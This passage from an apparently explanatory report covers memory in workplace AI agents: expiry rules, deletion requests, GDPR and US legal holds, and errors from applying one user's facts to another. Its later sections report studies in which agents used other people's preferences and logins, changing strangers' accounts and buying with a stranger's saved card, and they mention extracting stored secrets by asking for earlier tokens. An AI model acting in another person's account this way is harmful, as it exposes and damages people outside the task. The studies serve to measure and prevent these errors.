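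GitHub announced in January 2026 that Copilot's memories expired after 28 days. According to its later documentation, GitHub now deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, and the clock may restart when Copilot successfully checks and uses one. This avoids MemoryBank's problem with frequently used mistakes, because a memory has to pass a check as well as be used. Personal preferences have no code to check against, so Copilot uses its "best judgment" for those.

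GitHub tested the checks by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. The agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, though GitHub doesn't say how many cases it tried. In trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. In a separate test on past code changes, memory increased the precision of the reviews by 3% and their recall by 4%. These gains are worthwhile, but the trials and tests compared memory with no memory, so they don't show how much the source checks or the expiry rule contributed.

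The method works well for code because the code shows what is true now, whereas a chat message can be out of date. After Ruth lifts the freeze, her message of 10 June still gives 26 June as the end date, so an agent that checked its note against that message would confirm an outdated fact. It would also have to look for later messages on the subject, or check something that Brackwater keeps current, such as a release calendar. Ruth would then have to update the calendar, but only in that one place. The calendar would help with Colm's question only if it kept past entries and the reasons for them.

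VS Code's documentation advises developers to keep temporary task status out of Copilot's persistent memory. This is too strict for a shared agent, because a returning colleague needs to know about temporary conditions such as a freeze.

### Sensible lifetimes

The lifetimes in this table are the author's synthesis, and no study has tested them. The second column gives the time after which the agent should recheck an entry before relying on it. The last column shows whether the old version is worth keeping for questions about the past.

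| Kind of fact | Rely on it until | What to check | Keep the old version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary status, such as a broken test rig | The stated end, or one week if there is none | The person who posted it | Rarely |
| Freeze or other exception | The stated end, or two weeks if there is none | The owner or the release calendar | Yes, with the reason |
| Owner or approver | The next use | The staff directory, then the team's manager | Yes |
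| Technical convention | Six months, or a change to the tool concerned | The build settings or the owner | Yes, with the reason |
| Decision about a project | The end of the project or a new decision | Later messages from the people who decided | Yes, with the reason |
| Planned absence | The return date | The shared calendar | No |
| Personal preference | The person changes it, or a year without use | The person | No |

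Pluto Security's advice to review Claude Tag's notes periodically would help with facts that have no natural end date.

### Short lifetimes or a long history

The best argument for short lifetimes is that they remove outdated facts even when nobody notices a change. Anil's name would eventually drop out of memory even if nobody connected his farewell message to compiler approvals. The store also stays small, and no obsolete fact remains to be confused with the current one. If a fact still matters, somebody will probably mention it again.

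But some important facts come up rarely. If Brackwater renews a calibration certificate every January, a rule that deletes notes after 28 days without use would remove the instructions eleven months before anyone needed them. Deletion also removes the reasons for past decisions. An engineer who doesn't know why Ruth imposed the freeze might repeat the change that reset the alarm limits. And if the agent supersedes a correct note by mistake, the company needs the old version to correct the error.

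Brackwater can resolve most of this conflict by setting two periods, one for how long the agent may rely on an entry and another for how long the company keeps it. The agent would stop relying on the entry about the freeze in June, but Colm could still look it up in September. A company that already keeps its Slack messages may need only a link to the original message for the second period.

Brackwater could test whether keeping old facts is worth the effort. It could collect a few hundred decisions that changed over the past year and, like *PACMI*, ask three questions about each: one about what is true now, one that wrongly assumes the old fact still holds, and one about what was true before. The same model would answer using three kinds of memory: one that deletes entries after 28 days without use, one that shows old and new facts together, and one that shows old facts only for questions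 about the past. The test should replay a full year so that it includes annual tasks.

Brackwater would also need to know what its employees really ask. Let q be the share of their questions that concern the past, and w how many times worse a wrong answer about the present is than a wrong answer about the past. Keeping history is better if

q × (accuracy gained on the past) > (1 − q) × w × (accuracy lost on the present)

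Suppose keeping outdated facts raises accuracy on questions about the past from 10% to 70% and lowers it on questions about the present from 90% to 85%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the old facts are worth keeping once about 8% of questions concern the past. If a wrong answer about the present is five times as bad, because somebody might release firmware during a freeze, the threshold rises to about 29%. Hiding old facts from everyday questions might cut the loss on questions about the present to one percentage point, which would bring the threshold back to about 8% even if those mistakes are still five times as bad.

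## Deletion requests and legal duties to keep or erase

When Ruth Adler lifts a release freeze, the agent stops relying on the old entry but can keep it to answer questions about the past. A deletion request is stricter. Suppose Tomasz Wilk returns to work on 28 April and asks the agent to delete what he told it about his surgery. *LEDGER* (2026) turns such a request into a rule that software can test: the memory must never return the fact again, even to answer a question about the past.

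An agent can pass that test by no longer mentioning the surgery while the system still holds a record of it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) uses "forgetting" to mean that a memory becomes harder to retrieve but stays in storage. Ding and colleagues point out that gradually lowering an old entry's rank doesn't satisfy a deletion request, because the right question can still retrieve it. *GateMem*'s deletion tests require only that the agent not reveal the deleted information. That may be enough to keep the surgery from Tomasz's colleagues, but not from a thief who copies the database or a court that orders Brackwater to hand it over.

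Removing the text also works better in conversation than telling the model to forget it. In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 1,053 direct questions about facts that simulated users had told a system to forget. Systems that deleted the stored text revealed the fact less than 1% of the time. A model that kept the whole history and was only told to forget revealed it 17.0% of the time.

### Asking in conversation

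Many agents don't act on a deletion request at all. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 such requests into 50 simulated conversations. They also made a copy of each conversation without the requests, so that a system got no credit for forgetting something it had never stored. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent.

| System | Facts recalled when nobody asked to forget them | Direct questions passed after a request | Unrelated facts still recalled |
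|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 |
| A-Mem | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 |

Plain retrieval has no way to delete anything, so it stores "please forget my address" as one more message. LangMem forgot the most, but it also lost facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address.

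To pass completely, a system also had to avoid revealing the deleted information when asked indirectly, keep everything else and still be able to learn similar facts. The best combination of system and model did this for two of the 135 requests.

When Tomasz asks for a deletion, the software should show him the entries that came from his message, let him confirm, and then delete them itself. Brackwater shouldn't rely on the model to recognise the request and carry it out.

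### Where Tomasz's message survives

By late April, the message he sent on 10 February may exist in eight places.

| Place | What may remain | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | The original message | Deletion in Slack, if the company's settings allow it |
| The agent's session transcript | His words and the agent's reply | Deletion of the session |
| Extracted facts | "Away 2 March to 27 April", perhaps with the reason | Deletion of each entry |
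| Summaries | A handover plan based on his message and nine others | Rewriting or deletion |
| Search index | An embedding of the message | Rebuilding the index, or destroying its encryption key |
| Caches | A recent answer or search result | Expiry, or clearing the cache |
| Logs | The text sent to the model, or old versions of an entry | Redaction or a short retention period |
| Backups | Last night's copy of all the above | Overwriting, or destroying the encryption key |

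Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much information survives deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had the model Qwen2.5-7B write facts and summaries from them. They then deleted the original messages, searched every file as a thief would, and recovered 70 of the secrets. When they encrypted each message separately and destroyed the keys of the deleted ones, they still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into its facts and summaries.

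Deleting the notes as well may not be enough. In a small trial of Mem0, Ameur and colleagues searched for memories about three secrets and deleted every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three were still on disk. Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history file, and its database keeps deleted rows in unused space until something overwrites them.

Search indexes have a similar weakness. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a database for embeddings. Searches no longer returned the records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. Software can partly reconstruct text from an embedding. From 98 deleted biographies, the researchers recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of doctors'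 shorthand, so the danger depends on the kind of text. An attacker would need the raw files, which an administrator or anyone with a stolen backup would have.

### memorywire's deletion marker

Many databases delete records by hiding them, which is called soft deletion. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for agent memory in which every entry has a deleted_at field. At Brackwater it might look like this.

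| Entry | deleted_at | Does a search return it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Use compiler version 11 for release builds" | Empty | Yes |
| "Tomasz Wilk away for back surgery" | 28 April, 09:14 | No |
| "Anil Mehta approves compiler changes", awaiting review | −1 | Not until a reviewer approves it |

The software deletes an entry by recording the deletion time in a field on that entry. Searches skip every entry with this field filled in, but the text doesn't change, and clearing the field restores the entry. This is useful when somebody deletes the wrong thing, or when an administrator cleaning up after an attack may have removed too much.

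Memorywire soft-deletes entries by default. For privacy requests, the caller can ask for a hard delete, which removes the entry itself. The format can also send one request to several databases at once, and it reports each failure separately. Brackwater would have to read those reports, because one database may delete its copy while another keeps it. Munirathinam connected five databases, and in one of them, Cognee, deleting an entry by its ID did nothing because Cognee doesn't expose the internal ID it needs for deletion.

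A sensible compromise is to hide the entry at once, give Tomasz a week to change his mind, and then run the hard delete automatically.

### A summary that draws on nine other messages

The handover plan is harder to deal with than a single fact. Deleting it would lose what the other nine messages contributed, such as who was to test the March release, but leaving it unchanged could keep a mention of the surgery in memory.

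*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of handling such summaries in 50 test cases. Deleting only the original text left the secret recoverable from the summary in about 20% of cases, the same as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation, deleting it, or replacing the secret with "[REDACTED]" all reduced this to zero. But the secrets were random strings, which are easy to find and remove. A summary might refer to Tomasz's surgery as "his recovery", which a search for "surgery" would miss. Rewriting the plan from the other nine messages is safer because the tenth is not in the model's input.

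To do that, the system has to know which entries came from the deleted message, and provenance records show this. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system first withdraw everything derived from the deleted source, so that nobody can use it during the repair. The system then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, checks the results, and puts back only those that pass. Six ordinary memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use after a deletion, correction or software change. The new procedure left none in use, which follows from the design as long as the provenance records are complete.

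Rebuilding often fails, though. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the entries it tried to repair in one set of tests and 5.1% in the other. Most of the failures were entries that couldn't exist without the deleted source. The entries were records of software tools and long tasks, so a handover plan with nine good sources left should have a better chance of being rebuilt.

Ameur and colleagues avoid having to find the copies. Their system, Linera, encrypts every entry and computes the key of a derived entry d from the keys of its sources:

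k(d) = H(k(s₁), …, k(sₙ), r(d))

where H is a one-way function and r(d) a secret value for the entry itself. To delete a message, the system alters its master key so that it can never again produce that message's key. Nobody can then compute the key of the handover plan, or of anything later written from the plan, and old backups become unreadable too. In the test with 71 secrets, the thief recovered none.

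The guarantee holds only if the system counts everything the model had in front of it as a source. When Ameur and colleagues instead recorded just the three most similar texts, the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets leaked. But counting everything makes deletion spread widely. If people delete a random share p of all messages, an entry with f messages behind it survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

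At p = 1%, the ten-message handover plan has a 90% chance of surviving, while a summary of summaries built from 180 messages has a 16% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the notes when the model wrote them from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time. The four-message notes also produced better answers. This is another reason for Brackwater's agent to save short entries instead of digests.

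The losses can be repaired. After the 1% deletion, the session notes' question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages brought it back to 27.9 and took 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

Neither method reaches a copy outside the system. If Tomasz emailed the plan to Ruth in February, it is still in her inbox.

### Recovering a deleted fact from what is left

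Even after a system completely deletes a fact about a person, that person's other messages and pictures may reveal it. Wang and Zhang tested this with 300 facts about 38 invented people, each of whom had also given the agent images. In one case, the user deletes a preference for diving in warm tropical water. The system removes the text and every image filed under that fact, but the user's remaining pictures include a diving watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast.

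Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 36 of the 300 deleted facts (12.0%) from images filed under other facts. It recovered none without images and only one with other people's images, so it wasn't just guessing. GPT-4o recovered 9.3%. With real photographs instead of generated ones, the figure was 10.6%. The remaining text revealed more of the deleted facts (18.3%) than the images did, but 17 of the 36 facts recovered from images couldn't be recovered from text, so checking only the text would miss them.

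In a stricter form of deletion, a model searched the remaining images for anything related to the deleted fact. This cut recovery from images to 2.0%, but the model flagged 21.0% of the images for removal. The study didn't test this method on the text.

These tests use one person's own data, so they don't measure leaks between colleagues, but they show why Tomasz may want to delete more than one message. He may also have asked the agent for directions to a spinal clinic, or sent it a photograph of his desk with a back brace on the chair. The agent could show him related items and let him choose which to delete. Removing them automatically would be a mistake, since he may want to keep the photograph for another reason.

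### What European law requires

Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the data's purpose, whether or not anyone asks for deletion. The regulation sets no fixed periods. In *How long should personal data be held*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells companies to delete data securely once its purpose has ended, while taking account of any other law that requires them to keep it. The agent needed Tomasz's message to plan his handover. That purpose had ended by 28 April, so Brackwater should arguably have deleted the message from the agent's memory before he asked. The UK has kept near-identical rules since leaving the EU.

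Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it or never had a lawful reason to hold it. The right covers personal data in any form, so it applies to a line about Tomasz's back in a summary as well as to his original message. It doesn't let people delete everything they wrote. Brackwater still needs Ruth's compiler warning, for example, so if she leaves, the company could remove her name and keep the rest.

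The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and official tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The payroll department may therefore have to keep a record of Tomasz's sick pay, but that doesn't justify a second copy in the agent's memory.

The exception for legal obligations covers only those under the law of the EU or one of its member states, according to the article's full text, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces. An American rule doesn't count, so a company that wants to keep data for an American lawsuit would have to look to the exception for legal claims instead.

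Backups are more a practical problem than a legal one. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepts that deleted data may stay in a backup until the company overwrites it, provided the company doesn't use it for anything else. Brackwater would also need a list of deleted entries, because restoring an April backup in May would otherwise bring Tomasz's entry back.

### Duties to preserve

American law can require a company to keep data rather than erase it. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant evidence and suspend any automatic deletion that would destroy it. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if electronic information is lost because the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair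 the harm. The heaviest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company or deciding the case against it, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

Suppose an American customer writes to Brackwater on 15 June, threatening to sue over the firmware release that reset its meters' alarm limits. Ruth's messages about the freeze are now evidence. What the agent told engineers about releases and the memory entries it relied on may be evidence too. If the agent's memory deletes entries after 28 days without use, someone has to stop the deletion before the entries about the May release disappear. Destroying encryption keys would be especially risky, because nobody can undo it.

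Some industries have to keep records even when nobody is threatening to sue. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires stockbrokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. A reply that an agent sends to a broker's client would presumably count. It is less clear whether the agent's private notes would, so a brokerage should get legal advice before letting them expire.

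### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A duty to preserve can also cover the data of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news publishers brought similar claims. They argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might show the chatbot reproducing their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

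OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days. It objected that the order overrode its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. The order covered the free and personal plans and the Team plan for small businesses, now called ChatGPT Business. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans, as well as developers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

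The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved this on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep new deleted conversations had ended on 26 September. It still had to hold what it had already saved and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute over evidence, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

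The publishers' concern was reasonable, since deleted logs can't be examined. But the order covered millions of people's conversations to preserve evidence that might be in a few of them. For a company choosing an agent, this means that a lawsuit involving the supplier can override the supplier's promise to delete conversations within 30 days. An agreement that the supplier never stores conversations is stronger protection.

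### Retention settings in Slack and Microsoft 365

On paid plans, Slack keeps messages indefinitely unless the company sets a shorter period, which can differ between channels. The company can also keep the earlier text of messages that people edit or delete. If Brackwater does this, Slack still has the text of Tomasz's direct message after he deletes it and can no longer see it. Enterprise customers can place named employees under a legal hold, which preserves their messages and files even after someone deletes them or the normal retention period ends.

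An agent's reply in a channel is an ordinary Slack message, so these settings cover it, but they don't cover notes that the agent's supplier stores elsewhere. If a company sets Slack to delete messages after a year, Claude Tag may still have notes made from them, because Anthropic keeps those notes until somebody removes them.

Microsoft's compliance service, Purview, applies retention periods to employees' questions to Copilot and Copilot's answers. When an employee deletes a conversation, it disappears from view, but Microsoft keeps it in a hidden part of the mailbox for as long as a retention policy or legal hold requires. The employer's lawyers can still search it. Copilot's memories were exempt from retention rules in May 2026, so a memory could outlast the conversation it came from.

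Before launch, Brackwater should list every retention period that applies to a message and to everything made from it. If Slack messages are deleted after a year and the agent's transcripts after 30 days, but the notes are never deleted, the company keeps any information in the notes indefinitely.

### Keeping little and keeping a record

A company that keeps as little as possible has less for thieves to steal, less for opponents in court to demand, and fewer copies to trace when an employee asks for deletion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recognises that some systems shouldn't keep complete records, even though such records help with finding faults. It suggests removing sensitive fields, shortening retention periods, moving some material to a separately controlled store, or not collecting it at all.

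A company that keeps nothing can't explain what its agent did. If the agent wrongly tells an engineer that releases are open, someone needs to know which entry the agent used and who wrote it. The company may also have to show a regulator that it carried out a deletion, and Article 5 of the GDPR requires it to demonstrate that it follows the rules.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by not keeping everything in one place. No study has tested the arrangement suggested below.

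| Store | Contents | Who can read it | Kept until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Short entries | The agent, within each entry's scope | The entry expires or someone deletes it |
| Message archive | Original Slack messages | People with access in Slack, and the agent on their behalf | The end of Slack's retention period |
| Action log | Entry numbers, times, and who saved, used or deleted each entry, but no text | Auditors | Perhaps two years |
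| Legal hold | Copies of material relevant to a dispute | The company's lawyers | The end of the dispute |

The action log can prove that the software deleted entry 4127 at Tomasz's request without repeating the entry's text. Mem0's history file, by contrast, keeps the text of deleted entries. The log also provides the list of deletions that Brackwater needs after restoring a backup.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes another option, which is to move an expired item to an archive used only for audits and questions about the past. This suits Ruth's freeze but not Tomasz's surgery, because the archive still holds the text.

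Brackwater can test the arrangement by planting a few dozen invented secrets in test accounts, waiting until the agent has extracted facts and written summaries from them, and then requesting deletion. Testers would then question the agent, search every database file and log, and restore a backup to see whether anything comes back. They should look for paraphrases as well as exact words. The number of ordinary tasks the agent completes wouldn't reveal a failed deletion, because a task can succeed even when a deleted fact still influences the answer.

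Separate stores can't settle every case. Suppose Brackwater dismisses Tomasz in May and he claims that his surgery was the reason. His message of 10 February is now evidence of what the company knew, so the company has to keep it, even if he asked in April for it to be deleted and the software hasn't finished deleting it. The lawyers should copy the message to the legal hold, tell him they have done so, and let the deletion go ahead in the agent's working memory. Someone also has to record that his request is still pending, so that the company deletes the last copy when the dispute ends.

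## Errors from applying one person's facts to another

On 5 May Colm Brady asks the agent in a public channel how many flow meters Brackwater sold last year. He adds that "last year" means the financial year that ended on 31 March, because the figure is for the board. The agent gives him the right number and saves his definition for all staff. A week later, an engineer who is estimating warranty repairs asks the same question, but means the calendar year. The agent gives her the board's figure without telling her that it used Colm's definition.

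This is cross-user contamination, in which an agent gives one user a wrong result by applying something that was valid only for another. Nobody attacked the agent or disclosed a secret. Access rules wouldn't have prevented the error, because the engineer is allowed to read Colm's message and both sales figures.

### One user's "last year"

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied this mistake with an agent that answers questions about hospital records. In their main example, a user asks the agent to count last year's patients and gets the correct answer, 0. A second user asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, which makes the correct answer 2. The agent stores that exchange and, when a third user asks the original question, answers 2 instead of 0.

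They distinguish three types of contamination. Every request in the table was reasonable for the person who made it.

| Type | What the agent carries over | Hospital example | Slack example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of a term | It counts microbiology cultures as lab tests. | It treats #general as reserved for announcements and posts a survey in a smaller channel. |
| Transformation | A way of processing or presenting results | It answers "nonzero" instead of giving a number. | It adds an action item to every summary. |
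| Procedural | A way of doing the work | It counts a repeated procedure only once per patient. | It skips messages with links when counting activity. |

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such requests by hand and paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier conversation. They ran each task with and without that conversation in memory, three times each, and counted how often its presence changed the result. Two of the three datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records. For these, the agent stored past questions along with the code it had written to answer them. The third was a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent kept the whole conversation.

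The table gives the contamination rate in per cent, before and after a cleaning step.

| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Without cleaning, the overall rates ranged from 57% to 71%. An office would see much lower rates, because the researchers chose later tasks that were likely to go wrong. The hospital agent also had only five entries in memory and retrieved four of them for each question, so it nearly always read the troublesome one.

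The kind of failure is more worrying than the rate. On eICU, 98% of failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, the borrowed code often broke, and the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one, so Brackwater's engineer would put the wrong sales figure in her estimate.

### Cleaning entries before storage

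In the cleaning step, a model rewrites each exchange before the agent stores it. The model keeps the question and the general facts, and removes personal definitions, formatting requests and ways of working. If it can't separate them, the agent stores nothing.

This worked well on Slack, where the memory was all conversation, but less well on the hospital data, where the stored code still followed the old request. In one case, a user asked for the change in a patient's respiration as an absolute value, and the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaner deleted the request but left the code, so a later user who wanted the last reading minus the first got 26 instead of −1.

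A rounding rule is usually a single function that another program could find and delete, whereas a way of working can shape all of the code. Yang and colleagues suggest storing a clean description of the task and having the agent write new code each time, but they didn't test this. Writing new code would also take up some of the time that memory is supposed to save.

The results for cleaning may be too favourable because the cleaner's instructions listed several of the patterns used in the tests, including counting only unique items and answering "zero" or "nonzero". The experiment also didn't measure how much useful knowledge the cleaner removed. Ruth Adler's rule about the compiler is, like those patterns, a way of working, and a cleaner with these instructions might well delete it. Brackwater would do better to keep such rules and record when they apply.

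### Other people's preferences in newer models

The agent and the cleaner both ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The closest evidence is in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 3.6-27B, DeepSeek v4-flash, Gemma 4-26B and Gemini 3 Flash on coding and on services such as food delivery and travel.

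In one set-up, the agent could retrieve ten preferences at a time, usually seven from the current user and three from other people. The software labelled each preference with its owner, and the prompt told the agent not to apply other people's preferences, but it sometimes did. One agent ordered a milk tea hot because another user had once ordered it that way, although its own user wanted extra ice. Another booked a business-class flight to Seoul for someone who should have flown economy.

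The researchers looked at failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences. A checking model confirmed misuse in about 3.4% of these tasks in both services and coding. The highest rate was 10.7%, for Gemma on coding. These figures leave out successful tasks and any misuse the checking model missed, so they aren't comparable with the 57% to 71% above. But they show that a label and an instruction don't always stop a model from using the wrong person's preference.

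Other people's preferences can also crowd out the user's own. Hu and colleagues reserved seven of the ten places in each retrieval for the current user's preferences. When they removed this quota and ranked all preferences by similarity, fewer than two of the ten belonged to that user on average, and performance fell.

Brackwater could run Yang and colleagues' comparison on its own agent. It would select a few hundred questions that the agent answered using a colleague's entry, have the agent answer each one again without that entry, and ask the employee who asked the question which answer fits what they meant. This would also count the cases where the entry helped.

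### Another person's login

Misapplying a login is worse than misapplying a definition because it lets the agent act in somebody else's account, rather than just spoiling an answer. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that includes versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. They pooled 763 past logins from 99 users in one store and retrieved five notes from it for each of 414 tasks. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, the notes included another user's login.

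Retrieving a login does no damage by itself, so they separate three events. Exposure (E) means that another person's login reaches the model's input. Behaviour (B) means that the agent acts in that person's account. State change (S) means that something in the account is different afterwards. The probability of damage is

P(S) = P(E) × P(B | E) × P(S | B)

where P(B | E) is the probability that the agent uses a login it has seen, and P(S | B) the probability that this use changes the account. The formula is exact in AppWorld because an agent can enter another person's account only with a login from its input, and can change the audited records only from inside that account. If users could edit each other's shared files, for example, the formula would miss some of the damage. S also leaves out reading, which is the main harm when an agent opens the wrong mailbox.

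Agents rarely used the other people's logins that ordinary retrieval gave them. DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. A test that counted only how often agents were shown another person's login would have greatly overstated the danger of this memory.

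### A stress test with one wrong login

Next, So and colleagues made the mistake much easier to commit. In 35 tasks, they replaced the user's login for one app with another person's working login. The memory didn't include the name of the login's owner. Its heading described the logins as "recorded in my previous sessions" and available for the agent to use directly.

All seven models usually did. They used the other person's login in 28 to 33 of the 35 runs (80% to 94%), and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. For DeepSeek Flash, the formula gives

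P(S) = 1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35 ≈ 29%

The agents seldom noticed the mistake. In a separate set of tasks, DeepSeek Flash checked whose account it had entered after only 12 of 98 wrong logins. The benchmark's checks also missed some of these errors, and 29 runs across three models passed even though the agent had used another person's account. One of those runs passed all nine checks after the agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and had them sent to the stranger's address.

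These rates don't estimate how often agents misuse logins in real companies. The researchers removed the right login, offered a single wrong one, and described it as the user's own, so an agent that used it was arguably following instructions. When they put the user's login back beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5. With three wrong logins to choose from, misuse fell to 10 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.

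One of these conditions was common in the pooled store, though, where all the retrieved notes belonged to other people for 79.5% of the required apps. When So and colleagues retrieved only the closest note and worded it as the user's own record, DeepSeek Flash misused the login in 34 to 36 of 60 tasks. Estimating the real risk would require measuring how often workplace memories contain records like that.

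### Naming the owner

The simplest protection was to write the owner's name in the note. So and colleagues compared notes that were identical except for the name, such as "Earlier session: logged into Gmail" and "Earlier session for Norman Smith: logged into Gmail", each followed by the username and password. Across 305 pairs of runs, adding the name cut misuse from 92 runs to 1. Most of the improvement came from four of the seven models, because the other three rarely used the login even without a name.

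The position of the name mattered as well. The table shows how many of 35 runs misused the login.

| How the memory presented the other person's login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| The same, plus an instruction to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Record with the owner's name at the start | 4 | 3 |
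| Session note with no owner | 9 | 20 |
| Session note with the owner's name | 0 | 1 |
| Session note that wrongly names the current user as owner | 13 | 19 |
| Record that wrongly names the current user at the start | 32 | 30 |

When the record wrongly began with the current user's name, both models misused the login about as often as when the record had no named owner. The software should therefore copy the owner from the account that was signed in when the agent saved the note. Asking a model to identify the owner later is unreliable. In one test, a model identified the owners of 69% of unnamed notes, and of none when the usernames were phone numbers.

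When memory held only the user's own logins, three models also each completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks with session notes than with no memory. The agents looked up passwords more often with session notes than with records, whether or not the records included names, which suggests that they relied less on the notes. Putting the owner's name at the start of a record didn't reduce their reliance on memory, so this may be the better format.

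### Owner, conditions and source

Each entry for a definition or preference should include its owner (the person or group for whom it is true), its conditions (when it applies) and its source (who provided it, where and when). The owner and the source can differ. If Hana Weiss tells the agent that Colm likes figures in thousands, Colm is the owner and Hana is the source.

| Fact | Owner | Conditions | Source |
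|---|---|---|---|
| "Last year" means the year to 31 March | Finance department | Reports for the board | Colm Brady, public channel, 5 May |
| Leave prototypes out of fault counts | Anil Mehta | His weekly summary | Anil, direct message, 7 May |
| Use compiler version 11 | All staff | Release builds, until Ruth announces a fix | Ruth Adler, #engineering, 3 February |

When the engineer asks about last year's sales, the software can check that she isn't in the finance department, and the model can recognise that her question isn't about a board report. The agent should then use the calendar year or ask her which period she means. It should also state the period in its reply, as in "sales from January to December", so that she has a chance to notice if it chose the wrong one. Yang and colleagues recommend recording who an entry came from and where it applies, and checking it again before using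 it for someone else, but they didn't test how much this would help.

A name alone may not show which person a fact belongs to. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) combined ten conversations in one store, some with speakers who shared a name. For questions about those speakers, it found that 54.3% of the model's inputs contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30.1%. Brackwater should store the employee's Slack ID with each entry and use the name only for display.

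Spoken conversations are harder because the software has to recognise the voice first. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) points out that if the software confuses two people, it writes one person's information into the other's lasting profile. An entry from a meeting transcript should therefore stay out of personal profiles until the speaker confirms it.

Claude Tag's channel notes are not tied to individuals. This works for team-wide rules, but a personal preference may look like everyone's unless the note names the person. For example, a user named Colm should write "remember that Colm wants figures in thousands" instead of "remember that I want figures in thousands".

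### Keeping credentials out of memory

Passwords and access keys don't belong in memory, even when labelled with the right owner. In two of Claude Sonnet 5's 35 runs with correctly named notes, the agent combined its user's username with the other person's password. The login failed, but the agent had sent that password to the app.

A single key pasted into a chat can also end up in the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a draft list of risks for a common standard that connects agents to other software, includes secrets stored in a model's memory under its first risk. Microsoft's *MCP01* warns that even an innocent user could extract these secrets by asking for the tokens from earlier sessions.

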